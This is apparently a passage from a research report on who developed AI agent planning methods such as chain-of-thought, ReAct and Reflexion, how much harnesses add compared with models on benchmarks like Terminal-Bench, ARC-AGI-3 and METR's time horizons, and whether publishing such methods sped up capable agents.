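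Reflexion has no industry author. Yao told Latent Space that it was mostly the work of Noah Shinn, then a second-year undergraduate. Yao joined after Shinn had posted a first version, to help turn it into a conference paper. But Reflexion still depended on companies in ways that a table of affiliations doesn't show. It ran on OpenAI's models and extended ReAct, which Google had helped to produce.

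### Industry's share of AI research

Companies appear on this list much more often than in AI research as a whole. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson (2023) found that the share of papers at leading AI conferences with an industry co-author rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020. They report similar results under other definitions of an industry paper, but a very strict definition can give a much lower figure. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) found that 27.65% of papers on language processing had at least one industry author, but only 2.68% had industry authors alone.

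More recent counts also show universities publishing more papers than companies. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) attributes 4,851 papers on foundation models (large models that people adapt to many tasks) to academic institutions and 1,425 to companies, or 22% of the total. Google and Microsoft still published more of them than any other single institution. *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (2025) ranks Google first or second in papers on language models every year from 2019 to 2023, but universities had gained ground by 2024. That gain resembles the shift after 2022 among the twenty papers.

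The balance is reversed for models, most of which come from companies. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) attributes 11.5% of AI publications in 2024 to industry, but 91.6% of notable models in 2025. Industry produced 87 of these models, and a university produced one. A prompting method is much cheaper to develop than a model, which helps explain how an undergraduate could produce Reflexion.

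None of these counts shows who invented the techniques that products use. *Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023) comes closer. It traces the innovations in the ten largest publicly documented language models to the earliest paper that introduced each one. The models used Google's innovations, such as the transformer architecture, most often, and OpenAI's about a third as often. Meta and DeepMind, which the study counted separately from Google, came next. The study compares only companies, so it cannot give the universities' share. It also covers how developers build and train models rather than how agents plan, and it ends in June 2023.

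### Where the researchers went

Researchers can also take a method with them when they change jobs. Yao joined OpenAI in 2024 and left for the Chinese company Tencent in 2025. Jason Wei, the first author of the chain-of-thought paper, moved from Google to OpenAI in 2023 and to Meta in 2025. Eric Zelikman, who developed STaR at Stanford, went to Elon Musk's company xAI.

John Yang and Carlos Jimenez led SWE-agent, which Yao co-wrote. Yang went on to a doctorate at Stanford. Karthik Narasimhan, another co-author and Yao's supervisor at Princeton, also became head of research at Sierra, a company that makes customer-service agents. Earlier, according to Yao, Narasimhan was the second author of OpenAI's first GPT paper while a visiting scientist there, then turned down an offer to stay and went to Princeton. One of the people who later supervised ReAct therefore got part of his training at OpenAI.

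A hire shows that a company valued someone's skills, and it may also show what kind of work interested the company. Latent Space took OpenAI's hiring of Yao and Noam Brown, known for his work on game-playing AI, as a sign of interest in tool use and search. But a company may hire a tree-search researcher to build a browser agent, or may have been using tree search for years before the hire.

The evidence that a researcher brought a method to a new employer is stronger for Wei than for most, because OpenAI lists him among the contributors to its reasoning model o1. He had probably thought about such reasoning as much as anyone. But OpenAI's researchers could have learned the method from his paper, and public sources don't show which ideas Wei brought and which his colleagues already knew.

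A company can also learn from researchers it doesn't hire. After the Reflexion paper, OpenAI and Sierra both approached Shinn, and he chose Sierra. There he and two other university researchers, Yao and Narasimhan, worked on tau-bench, a customer-service benchmark. Anthropic took the sample definition for its "think" tool from tau-bench.

Employers can slow the movement of staff to rival companies. Google DeepMind has used noncompete agreements to keep some staff from joining rivals for up to a year, according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025). Most of the papers above appeared within a period of less than two years, so a year is more than half of that period.

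### Restrictions on publication

Google, which contributed most to the list, has since become more cautious about publishing. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, based on accounts from seven current and former scientists (cited in The Next Web, *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). An extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) describes a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers often had to convince several staff members that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now."

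Besides useful methods, DeepMind held back work that showed Google's models performing worse than others and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Readers may therefore get a distorted picture of how well a method works, even if they learn that it exists.

Huang and Weinberg reported in *A Meta Change on Publishing Research Causes a Stir* that later in 2025 Meta introduced an additional review for its research laboratory, FAIR. A company spokesperson denied that Meta had prevented researchers from publishing, according to heise online's *FAIR*. The two accounts are compatible, since a review can delay or discourage publication without forbidding it.

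OpenAI and Anthropic publish much of their work as blog posts and technical reports, which conventional counts leave out. *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026) describes a study by John Ioannidis and colleagues of 317 private AI companies that had been worth over $1 billion. More than half had never published a paper or preprint with one of their own researchers as first or corresponding author. OpenAI received nearly 40% of the citations in the sample, yet only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had five or more qualifying papers. The study did not count blog posts or technical reports, so it would miss Anthropic's guide to building agents and its account of its research system.

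Nur Ahmed, who led the study of conference papers, told the same outlet that AI companies often gain little from disclosing their findings, whereas patents protect published findings in the drug industry. Google patented parts of the transformer, for example, but Mohamed Abdalla of the University of Alberta observed that nobody paid Google for it.

Secrecy also affects outside research on the companies' systems. Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what outside evaluators can publish because they worry about trade secrets, according to Stan (2026) in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*.

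A count of published methods leaves out those that frontier laboratories kept private, so it understates their contribution by an unknown amount. Suppose the laboratories had developed ten more methods of equal importance in the same period without publishing them. They would then have taken part in 20 of 30 methods instead of 10 of 20, raising their share from 50% to 67%. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) acknowledges that its own catalogue of technical advances has the same problem, because it relies on open models and so misses innovations inside Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

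The bias is probably smaller for 2022, when Google still published freely, than for later years. The bias also makes trends hard to interpret. Stanford HAI reports that the number of industry papers among the 100 most cited fell from 19 in 2022 to 6 in 2024. Companies may have done fewer important studies or published fewer of them. The report also appears to count joint papers separately, so the fall could reflect more papers written with universities.

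## How much capability the methods added

Counting papers shows who published planning methods, but not how much those methods improved agents. An agent's score depends on both the model and the scaffold around it, and companies often change both at once. To separate the two effects, a researcher has to hold one fixed while changing the other.

### Two models in two harnesses

Running one model in several scaffolds measures the effect of the scaffold. Running several models in one scaffold measures the effect of the model. The smallest test that does both uses two models, A and B, and two harnesses, 1 and 2. If S(A, 1) is the score of model A in harness 1, then:

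effect of the harness on model A = S(A, 2) − S(A, 1)

effect of the model in harness 1 = S(B, 1) − S(A, 1)

interaction = [S(B, 2) − S(B, 1)] − [S(A, 2) − S(A, 1)]

The interaction is zero if harness 2 helps both models equally. A large interaction means the value of the harness depends on which model runs in it.

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports scores that fit this design. Each model started with a harness whose only tool was a command shell, then revised it using its results on 45 practice tasks. For two of the models, the table shows the share of 34 other tasks each one solved. All the tasks came from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work.

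| | Original harness | Revised harness | Effect of the harness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.4% | 53.0% | −1.4 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 72.1% | 0 |
| Effect of the model | +17.7 points | +19.1 points | |

Scores differed by 18 or 19 points between models but hardly at all between harnesses. Each score is an average of two runs, so the drop of 1.4 points amounts to one task in one run. The comparison is not fully controlled, because each model revised its own copy of the harness and the two revised versions differ.

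Many published comparisons don't separate the effect of the model from that of the scaffold. Rombaut's example is a study that compared OpenHands running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Prometheus running on DeepSeek-V3. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project led by Princeton researchers, avoids this problem by varying models and scaffolds separately.

### Gains expressed as training compute

An early attempt to put the gains from different methods on one scale came in December 2023, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, by Tom Davidson and three colleagues. They asked how much more computing power a developer would have needed in training to get the same improvement. Suppose a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score with the help of a method, and a model without the method would need compute C′ to match it. The compute-equivalent gain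 is then

CEG = C′ / C

On the GSM8K benchmark, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM model solved 29.9% of the problems with chain-of-thought, while the 540-billion-parameter model solved 17.9% without it. Google trained both on the same amount of text, so the larger model took about nine times as much compute to train (540 / 62 ≈ 9). Chain-of-thought therefore improved performance on this benchmark by at least as much as a ninefold increase in training compute.

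Davidson and colleagues applied the same reasoning to other methods:

| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | Computation per answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chain-of-thought | Over 9 on several benchmarks | Up to 10 times as much |
| Toolformer | From 1 (no gain) on translation to over 20 on facts and mathematics | No increase |
| WebGPT | Over 13 on one set of questions | No increase |
| LATS | Over 10 on HumanEval | About 80 times as much |
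| Tree of Thoughts | Too little data | About 100 times as much |

"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" (2023) estimated how much extra training compute would improve a model as much as each method it surveyed. Most of the methods were equivalent to more than 5 times the training compute, and some to more than 20 times. Where a method needed fine-tuning, this typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. However, some of the methods made every answer far more expensive.

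The estimates are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and relied on the results in each method's own paper, and the method's developers may have chosen benchmarks that suited it. For LATS on HotpotQA, they calculated a gain of about 400 from two data points, in a test where LATS received feedback on whether each answer was correct. Their estimate for fine-tuning and majority voting on the MATH benchmark was 1.2 million. They found some of these values implausible. An estimate can also be high because extra training barely helps on a benchmark, rather than because the method helps a lot.

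The measured gains also depend on which models were tested. Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains from chain-of-thought when they used data from newer models. Their figure for LATS comes from GPT-3.5, which beat GPT-4 on HumanEval when it used LATS, but Kapoor and colleagues later found that LATS did not improve GPT-4's performance on the same benchmark. The measure doesn't work for tasks that a model cannot attempt without a scaffold, such as playing Minecraft, so it misses part of what a scaffold adds.

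### Small agents and commercial harnesses

Mini-SWE-agent, the minimal version of SWE-agent, is about 100 lines of Python. It runs a simple loop, gives the model a command shell as its only tool, keeps the whole history, and stops when it reaches a cost or step limit. It has no to-do list, subagents or tree search. According to Barbaste and colleagues, its reported results on SWE-bench Verified are in the same range as those of harnesses about a thousand times larger.

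Its developers reported these results, and the systems used different models at different times. The comparison shows that a good score doesn't require a large harness. Larger ones may still be useful, because much of their code handles permissions, error recovery and costs, which the benchmark doesn't score. With GPT-4 Turbo in 2024, the same team had found that SWE-agent solved about 7 percentage points more issues with its special tools than with an ordinary shell. The team's later return to the shell suggests that newer models need less help from such tools.

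Other comparisons on coding tasks do find an effect. Epoch AI has reported that changing the scaffold alone can shift a model's score on SWE-bench Verified. *The State Of AI Harness Engineering 2026* (Zaninotto, 2026) cites a test by the software company Composio that ran one model in eight harnesses on the same 25 tasks. Success rates ranged from 68% to 88%, a difference of five tasks. If eight identical harnesses each had a 78% chance on every task, the best and worst would typically differ by five or six tasks through luck. Luck would matter less if some tasks were always easy and others always hard, but the test is still weak evidence.

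*Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), by the research organisation METR, is a more careful comparison of the companies' harnesses with METR's own scaffolds. METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that an AI agent completes half the time.

| Model | METR's scaffold | Company's harness | How often the company's harness came out ahead |
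| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | ReAct | Claude Code | 50.7% |
| GPT-5 | Triframe | Codex | 14.5% |

The last column comes from redrawing the results at random many times and recalculating both horizons each time. For Opus 4.5, each horizon was the longer one in about half of the redraws. For GPT-5, Codex usually had the shorter horizon. The difference was not statistically significant for either model.

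METR's version of ReAct is a plain loop of actions and results. Triframe adds planning before every action. One model call gives advice, several others propose actions, and several more compare and rate the proposals. Only the highest-rated action runs, which amounts to a search one step deep. METR's preliminary results suggest that GPT-5 did better with Triframe than with ReAct but Opus 4.5 did worse, so the extra planning at each step had no consistent benefit.

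One run in Claude Code also showed a drawback of written plans. Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan and identified its solution as poor only at the last step. It then submitted the solution instead of trying another approach. METR suggests that the model may tend not to uncheck items it has already marked as done.

METR gave Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in a second test in Claude Code, and the result barely changed, so a shortage of tokens probably doesn't explain the lack of a gain. But METR used GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-Codex, the version OpenAI tuned for its harness. METR's researcher doubted that GPT-5-Codex would more than double the time horizon, but the test can't rule out a doubling, which would be a substantial gain.

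The tests also had no user, though GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering further help. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that much of the recent improvement in real work came from Claude Code and Codex, and that METR's chart doesn't show this improvement because METR doesn't test models in those harnesses. A reply points out that METR had tested both. The post could still be partly right, because a harness may help most when a person can approve a plan, answer a question or interrupt a bad edit.

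### A harness that a model rewrites

Researchers can have a model improve a harness, then check which changes matter, instead of comparing finished harnesses. Lin and colleagues did this in 2026 with a method called Agentic Harness Engineering. A program runs an agent on a set of tasks, studies the logs, edits the harness and repeats. It can change the prompts, tools, memory and middleware (code that runs between the model and its tools).

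Barbaste and colleagues report that the harness started with only a shell and that the improved version also worked for models from other companies. Lin and colleagues then tested the components separately and found that tools, middleware and long-term memory accounted for the improvement, while the new system prompt did not help on its own. Chain-of-thought, ReAct and Plan-and-Solve all began as text in a prompt, so this result is some evidence that such text now adds little to a coding agent.

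Wang and colleagues found that much of the apparent benefit of this method can come from repeated attempts. They gave each approach five rounds and averaged the results over three models:

| Approach, on all 89 Terminal-Bench tasks | Without access to the tests | With access to the tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One attempt with the original harness | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Harness revised over five rounds | 67.4% | 69.7% |
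| Best of five separate attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |

The 82.0% is inflated because the program could pick any attempt that passed the benchmark's own tests. But separate attempts also did better when the model had to choose among them without the tests. On the 34 tasks the models had not used for practice, the revised harnesses scored 63.2% on average, the same as the original.

This doesn't fully refute Lin and colleagues, because Wang and colleagues switched off the part of the method that looks for existing harnesses elsewhere, and more than five rounds might have produced a better harness. Wang and colleagues suggest that a shell and a basic prompt are enough for most of the Terminal-Bench tasks a model can solve, and that the remaining failures therefore come from the model.

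The measured effects were much larger on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games in which the agent has to discover the rules by playing. An agent's score, from 0 to 100, depends on the levels it completes and how many actions it takes compared with a human. In this test, the agents could revise the harness separately for each game while they played.

| | Fixed harness | Harness revised during play | Effect of the harness |
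| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 21.1 | 38.2 | +17.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43.3 | 77.5 | +34.2 |
| Effect of the model | +22.2 | +39.3 | |

Here the harness mattered almost as much as the model, and the interaction between the two was large, at 17.1 points. Opus 4.8 gained twice as many points as GPT-5.6 Terra, although both improved on their starting scores by about 80%. When the agents could revise only the memory, Opus 4.8 scored 59.3 and GPT-5.6 Terra scored 25.9, so the skills and tools they wrote also mattered. One such tool showed what had changed between two frames of a game.

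Writing reusable programs during play is close to what Voyager did in Minecraft. But these gains came from adapting to one game at a time, and *Continual-ARC* (2026) found little value in the material another harness stored for later. That harness solved 65.8% of ARC-AGI-3 levels whether or not researchers wiped this material, compared with 25.8% for the model alone. *Continual-ARC* therefore credits the gain to the harness's way of playing.

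### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

On the same day in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in one harness and 99.9% in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The two results used different settings for how much the model reasons, so the table compares the harnesses at the same setting.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
| --- | --- | --- |
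| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |

The harnesses differ in how much of its earlier work the model receives. The Standard harness drops the oldest turns once the history passes 175,000 characters. That is about 42 frames of a game, since each frame is a grid of 64 by 64 cells, at one character per cell. This harness also sends back only the model's visible notes, not its private reasoning. The Provider Adapter preserves the reasoning between requests and summarises old turns when the history gets too long, using features that OpenAI designed for its models.

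The difference is therefore in context management rather than planning. Neither harness adds a planner, a tree search or a team of agents. The original ReAct loop also kept earlier reasoning by leaving every thought in the prompt, so that idea is not new.

OpenAI had tested the same two features on GPT-5.6 Sol in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the features raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output tokens to about a sixth. OpenAI benefits from a higher score, but it also uses both features in ChatGPT and Codex, so a test without them understates what its products can do. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that standard settings keep comparisons between companies fair.

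OpenAI measured the two features only together. Lencevicius (2026), in *When the harness decides success*, changed the parts one at a time for Gemini 3.8 Flash on four of the games:

| Configuration | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Standard harness | 9.2 |
| Old turns summarised instead of dropped | 63.1 |
| The same, without the instruction to take notes | 36.3 |
| Provider Adapter, which also keeps the reasoning | 71.8 |

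Summarising old turns closed most of the gap when the Standard harness's instruction to take notes was kept. Removing that instruction lowered the score by 27 points. The Provider Adapter also lacks the instruction, but it keeps the model's reasoning as well, which more than made up for the loss. Each score comes from only one counted run per game, and Lencevicius doesn't consider the result firm. Two runs of one game in the Standard harness scored 58 and 18. He also chose games where the gap was already known to be large.

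His controlled experiment is more convincing. A model saw a fact early in a task and needed it later, after the harness had dropped the turn that contained it. The model succeeded in all 200 trials where it could look the fact up again, but in only 7.5% of the 200 trials where it couldn't, which is about the same as guessing. A coding agent that forgets the contents of auth.ts can usually open the file again, whereas an agent playing an ARC-AGI-3 game can't easily recover a rule it worked out many moves ago. Coding agents may therefore lose less from poor context management than the ARC-AGI-3 scores suggest.

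The harness explains only part of Astra's lead over earlier models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which some reports compared, come from different harnesses. In the Standard harness, switching from Sol to Astra raised the score from 7.8% to 62.7%.

### Longer tasks with a similar loop

METR's time horizons extend this kind of comparison over several years. In the method set out in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), people and agents attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to the agents' results. In simplified form, the probability that an agent completes a task is

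P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, h is the agent's time horizon, and β controls how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that probability is 50%. A horizon of two hours means that the agent completes half the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, not that it runs for two hours.

The horizons have risen quickly:

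- Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, had a horizon of about 4 minutes, and o1-preview, released that September, about 15. Both are approximate readings from a talk by METR's Becker, summarised by AI Engineer.
- GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes, and METR gives a range of 75 to 350 minutes.
- An early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours on METR's chart of May 2026. METR considers anything longer unreliable with its current tasks.

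A rise from 4 minutes to 16 hours is a 240-fold increase, or nearly eight doublings, in about two years. Over the same period, METR relied mainly on three scaffolds: Triframe, ReAct, and the older Modular, which closely resembles ReAct. Even if the best commercial harness doubled a model's horizon, which METR's tests did not find, it would account for only one of the eight doublings. Better models are therefore a much more likely explanation for the rise than better scaffolds. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because METR also changed its tasks and didn't use the same scaffold for every model.

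However, "better models" includes methods that models learned in training, such as o1-preview's chain of thought and the ReAct format of Alibaba's research agent. A comparison of models and harnesses counts the benefit of such a method as an effect of the model, even if the idea came from a paper about prompts.

To measure how much a method absorbed into training contributes, a laboratory would have to train the same model twice, with and without the method, and test both versions in the same harness. ReAct did this on a small scale in a fine-tuning experiment. No laboratory has published such an experiment for the models behind Claude Code or Codex, and two full training runs would be very expensive.

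## Whether publication brought capable agents forward

A planning method can improve an agent a great deal without making capable agents arrive much sooner. If another team would have found the same method a month later, publishing it gained only a month. Nobody can observe when capable agents would have appeared without the papers, but the time between papers and products gives some clues, as do cases where several people had the same idea.

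### From paper to product

The table shows early uses of eight methods and each link's grade on the scale of influence. Companies may have used some of the methods earlier without disclosing it.

| Method | Paper | Open implementation | Training or product use | Lag | Link |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chain-of-thought | Jan 2022 | Prompts printed in the paper | STaR (research), Mar 2022 | 2 months | Documented use |
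| | | | OpenAI's o1, Sep 2024 | 32 months | Resemblance |
| ReAct | Oct 2022 | LangChain, by Mar 2023 | Codex CLI, Apr 2025 | 30 months | Resemblance |
| | | | Tongyi DeepResearch, 2025 | About 3 years | Documented use |
| Reflexion | Mar 2023 | Researchers' code, 2023 | FireAct (research), Oct 2023 | 7 months | Documented use |
| Plan-and-Solve | May 2023 | LangChain, 2023 | Claude Code's to-do tool, 2025 | About 2 years | Resemblance |
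| Tree of Thoughts | May 2023 | Researchers' code, 2023 | No commercial use confirmed | | |
| Voyager | May 2023 | Researchers' code, 2023 | Agent Skills, Oct 2025 | 29 months | Resemblance |
| AutoGen | Aug 2023 | Released with the paper | Claude Code's subagents, by Jun 2025 | At most 22 months | Resemblance |
| SWE-agent's interface | May 2024 | Researchers' code, 2024 | Anthropic's guide to agents, Dec 2024 | 7 months | Shared terms |

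Outside developers could try most of these methods within months, but similar features usually took two to three years to reach commercial products. The date for o1 comes from *Reasoning Models Weren't Born in 2024* (2026), which traces the model's lineage back four years.

A short lag doesn't show that a paper led to a product. OpenAI introduced function calling four months after Meta published Toolformer, but it had trained WebGPT to issue commands in 2021 and may have started work on function calling before Toolformer appeared. Both companies may have independently noticed that models had become good enough to write tool calls. A long lag doesn't rule out influence either, since a laboratory may need a better model or an expensive training run before it can use an idea.

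### The later of two dates

A capable agent needs both a planning method and a good enough model, so it can't arrive before the later of the two. Suppose a method becomes available at date P if its inventors publish it and d months later if they don't, and a good enough model arrives at date M. Publication then brings the agent forward by

max(P + d, M) − max(P, M)

ReAct appeared in October 2022. If someone else would otherwise have published the same idea six months later, in April 2023, then publishing ReAct brought capable agents forward by six months if a good enough model already existed in October, by three months if the model arrived in January, and not at all if it arrived in April or later. Publishing a method can't bring agents forward by more than the time until someone else would have published it, so if others were only months away, the gain was months at most.

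This limit applies to one method at a time, and delays can add up. If each of four methods built on the one before and took three months longer to find, the last would arrive a year late. The formula also assumes that publication doesn't affect when good models arrive, which is doubtful for chain-of-thought because researchers soon used it in training. It further assumes that whoever found the method later would share it, since a method kept secret would have helped only the company that found it.

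### Step-by-step answers before 2022

People were getting language models to reason in steps well before the chain-of-thought paper. In 2020 many of them used GPT-3 through AI Dungeon, a text adventure game. The writer Gwern's *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory* lists screenshots from that year in which users of the forum 4chan got characters in the game to talk through arithmetic problems. These gamers only prompted a model to reason, whereas o1 and DeepSeek-R1 were trained to do it. The journalist Alex Reisner therefore went too far when he argued in The Atlantic in April 2026 that AI companies are merely copying the gamers' trick.

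Robertson went further that year in *You can probably amplify GPT3 directly*. He asked GPT-3 how to add up a list of numbers, and it helped him split the job into taking the first item and keeping a running total. He then used a separate GPT-3 session for each part. GPT-3 made mistakes with larger sums, but the procedure resembles least-to-most prompting and the use of subagents. A commenter suggested having GPT-3 check its own output, nearly three years before Reflexion and Self-Refine.

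In November 2021, Nye and colleagues at Google turned the idea into a research method in their paper on scratchpads, which trained models to write out intermediate work before an answer. To add 29 and 57, for example, a model would first add 9 and 7, write down the 6 and carry the 1, then add the remaining digits to get 86. Models also traced computer programs by writing down the values of the variables after each line. Wei and colleagues' main advance, two months later, was to show that a few worked examples in a prompt could produce similar behaviour in a large model across many kinds of problem.

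Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI, recalls in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023) that people there discussed chain-of-thought prompting before the company trained GPT-3, and that several users found it independently within two months of the model's release. He thinks it failed to spread because few people had access to GPT-3 and the technique didn't yet work very well. About 18 months passed between the first examples and Wei and colleagues' paper, so having the idea was not enough to get it widely used.

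### Precursors of ReAct and skill libraries

Other work besides WebGPT and Inner Monologue also closely resembled ReAct. In November 2021 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, offered $20,000 for each long text-adventure transcript annotated with the narrator's thoughts. It wanted to use the transcripts to train models to show their thinking. Yao's prototype of ReAct, also for text adventure games, dates from about the same time. In October 2022, the month the ReAct paper appeared, Press and colleagues published Self-Ask, a method in which a model generates follow-up questions for itself, which a program can send to a search engine.

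Other similar methods were also published close together. Reflexion and Self-Refine appeared in the same month as each other, and so did Tree of Thoughts and a paper by Xie and colleagues, also in Gwern's directory, in which a model scores its own partial reasoning to guide a search.

Skill libraries predate Voyager. DreamCoder, a system that researchers at MIT and elsewhere described in 2020, solved programming problems and saved useful pieces of its solutions as functions for later problems. It did not use a large language model, whereas Voyager had GPT-4 write the programs. Programmers have kept libraries of reusable code for much longer.

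These cases suggest that publication brought methods that combine reasoning with search forward by a matter of months, and probably did the same for reflection. But they don't show what would have happened if nobody had published anything. Self-Ask and ReAct both built on chain-of-thought, so their timing shows how quickly researchers found the next step once that paper was public. Other researchers who were close to finding a published method may also have relied on earlier papers.

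### A recipe anyone could copy

The best argument that publication mattered starts from the fact that step-by-step prompting failed to spread for 18 months. Robertson wrote in the comments under his post that finding the right prompts was "not trivial" and that he had almost quit several times. A reader who tried similar prompts got increasingly confused replies. Wei and colleagues published scores on standard benchmarks, a warning that small models wouldn't benefit, and eight examples anyone could paste into a prompt.

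Other researchers built on this quickly. STaR followed within two months and "Let's think step by step" within four. Gwern's directory lists about twice as many works from 2022 as from 2021, but this is weak evidence of the paper's effect, because the directory is one person's selection and interest in language models was growing anyway.

Papers also attract people and money. OpenAI hired both Wei and Yao, and a laboratory deciding whether to invest in agents could point to results others had already measured. Published failures can save time. After DeepSeek reported failing to train a model with Monte Carlo tree search, another laboratory had a reason to try something else first. None of these effects can be dated, however, and ChatGPT's success in late 2022 probably brought more money into the field than any planning paper did.

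### Waiting for better and cheaper models

The timing of ReAct's spread fits a different explanation, which is that models became cheaper to use. The paper came out in October 2022, but loops of this kind became popular in March 2023, the month GPT-4 was released. Willison (2023), in *The surprising ease and effectiveness of AI in a loop*, linked to an article by Matt Webb on LangChain and ReAct. Webb pointed out that a tenfold cut in the price of OpenAI's ChatGPT model had made such loops much more affordable. A loop calls the model many times for each task, so a price cut saves more money on a loop than on a single answer.

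Even then, most loops didn't work well. Christiano observed that LangChain and AutoGPT had become popular before they worked in practice, and that several people had developed such tools independently. He expected work on particular products to matter more than general innovations like these. METR's measurements also fit this explanation, since time horizons grew about 240-fold while the scaffolds stayed similar.

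If models were the bottleneck, M came after P + d and the planning papers saved little or no time. But publication could have brought forward the models themselves, even if it did little for the scaffolds. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted by Willison (2025), wrote that models trained on checkable rewards "spontaneously develop strategies" that look like reasoning. If he is right, a laboratory could have built o1 without the chain-of-thought paper. However, DeepSeek told R1-Zero to think before it answered, so its developers already knew what they were looking for.

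### Who needed the papers

Publication probably helped open-source and smaller developers most. OpenAI had discussed step-by-step reasoning internally and had built a browsing agent before either idea was well known outside the company. An independent developer had neither the staff nor the computing power to do the same, but could build a ReAct agent with LangChain and pay OpenAI for each call. Alibaba, which is large but was not an early leader in this work, credits ReAct for Tongyi DeepResearch.

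Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, suggested a reason for this in a comment on Christiano's post. Another commenter had cited Voyager as proof that an elaborate scaffold can help. Habryka accepted the example but wondered whether such scaffolds existed mainly because of an "access gap", since outsiders could prompt GPT-4 but couldn't train it. He thought OpenAI would probably use a lot of reinforcement learning and only a little scaffolding. OpenAI later built Codex and deep research roughly that way.

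Published methods that help smaller developers don't necessarily bring the first capable agent forward, because the leading companies may already know what the papers report. But that help can narrow the gap, and a leading company that sees rivals catching up may release its own agent sooner. No public source measures the size of this effect for Claude Code or Codex.

### Should researchers publish?

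Researchers concerned with AI risk disagree about whether earlier agents are a good thing. In 2023 Anthropic said that it rarely published research on capabilities because it didn't want to speed up AI progress. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind told TIME that the industry's habit of publishing openly might have to end. By contrast, Christiano, who was then running the Alignment Research Center, wanted its evaluations team, which later became METR, to share more of what it learned about agents.

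His claim covered test tasks, results, descriptions of agents' strengths and weaknesses, and small design improvements that are hard to separate from the results. He did not recommend deliberately speeding up agent development, though he tentatively guessed that better agent designs were good for safety overall. He worried less about the speed of development than others did, for two reasons.

First, he thought agents built from language models were unusually safe, because people could understand the steps they took. Second, he feared an "overhang". If companies spent billions on models and only millions on agents, a small later investment could suddenly make existing models far more capable. He thought improving agents early would use up the easy gains and make later progress slower.

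Christiano put rough numbers on this. He guessed that speeding up progress by one day now, through better agents, would give back half a day later. A later day would also be worth about twice as much, because researchers could study systems closer to the dangerous ones. If r is the number of days returned and v is the value of a later day compared with one now, the net benefit is

r × v − 1

His central guesses, r = 0.5 and v = 2, give a result of zero, which makes the acceleration neutral. He considered any r from 0 to 0.9 reasonable, which gives a range from −1 to +0.8 days when v is 2. He also thought v could be much higher than 2. The formula makes the disagreement clearer, but the answer depends almost entirely on the guesses for r and v. For information about capabilities in general, he made what he called a wild guess that the benefits were 5 to 10 times as large as the downsides.

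Critics attacked the argument at several points:

- Habryka expected companies to train agents from start to finish on complicated tasks, which would leave few steps that people could read. He still thought that sharing information about capabilities was probably good.
- One commenter replied to the overhang argument that early work on agents also teaches people to build better ones, so developers could exploit a stronger model faster when it arrived.
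- Another argued that the main issue was whether someone would have built the same agent anyway. Testing a risky design that hobbyists are about to try does little harm, but inventing a better one might.
- A commenter who mostly favoured secrecy worried that it could backfire. Safety researchers who don't share what they know may be surprised by developments that capabilities researchers discuss openly.

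In November 2023, *Two New Requests for Proposals* (Cotra, 2023) announced funding from the foundation Open Philanthropy for benchmarks of agents and studies of their effects. Cotra had asked 47 senior people working on risks from AI whether funding such work would do more good than harm, and 25 of the 30 who replied answered favourably. The funding calls excluded projects to build more capable agents, so the survey does not measure opinion on publishing papers like ReAct. One objection to the plan was that hard limits on capabilities would be more useful than measurements, because nobody knew how to respond once dangerous capabilities appeared.

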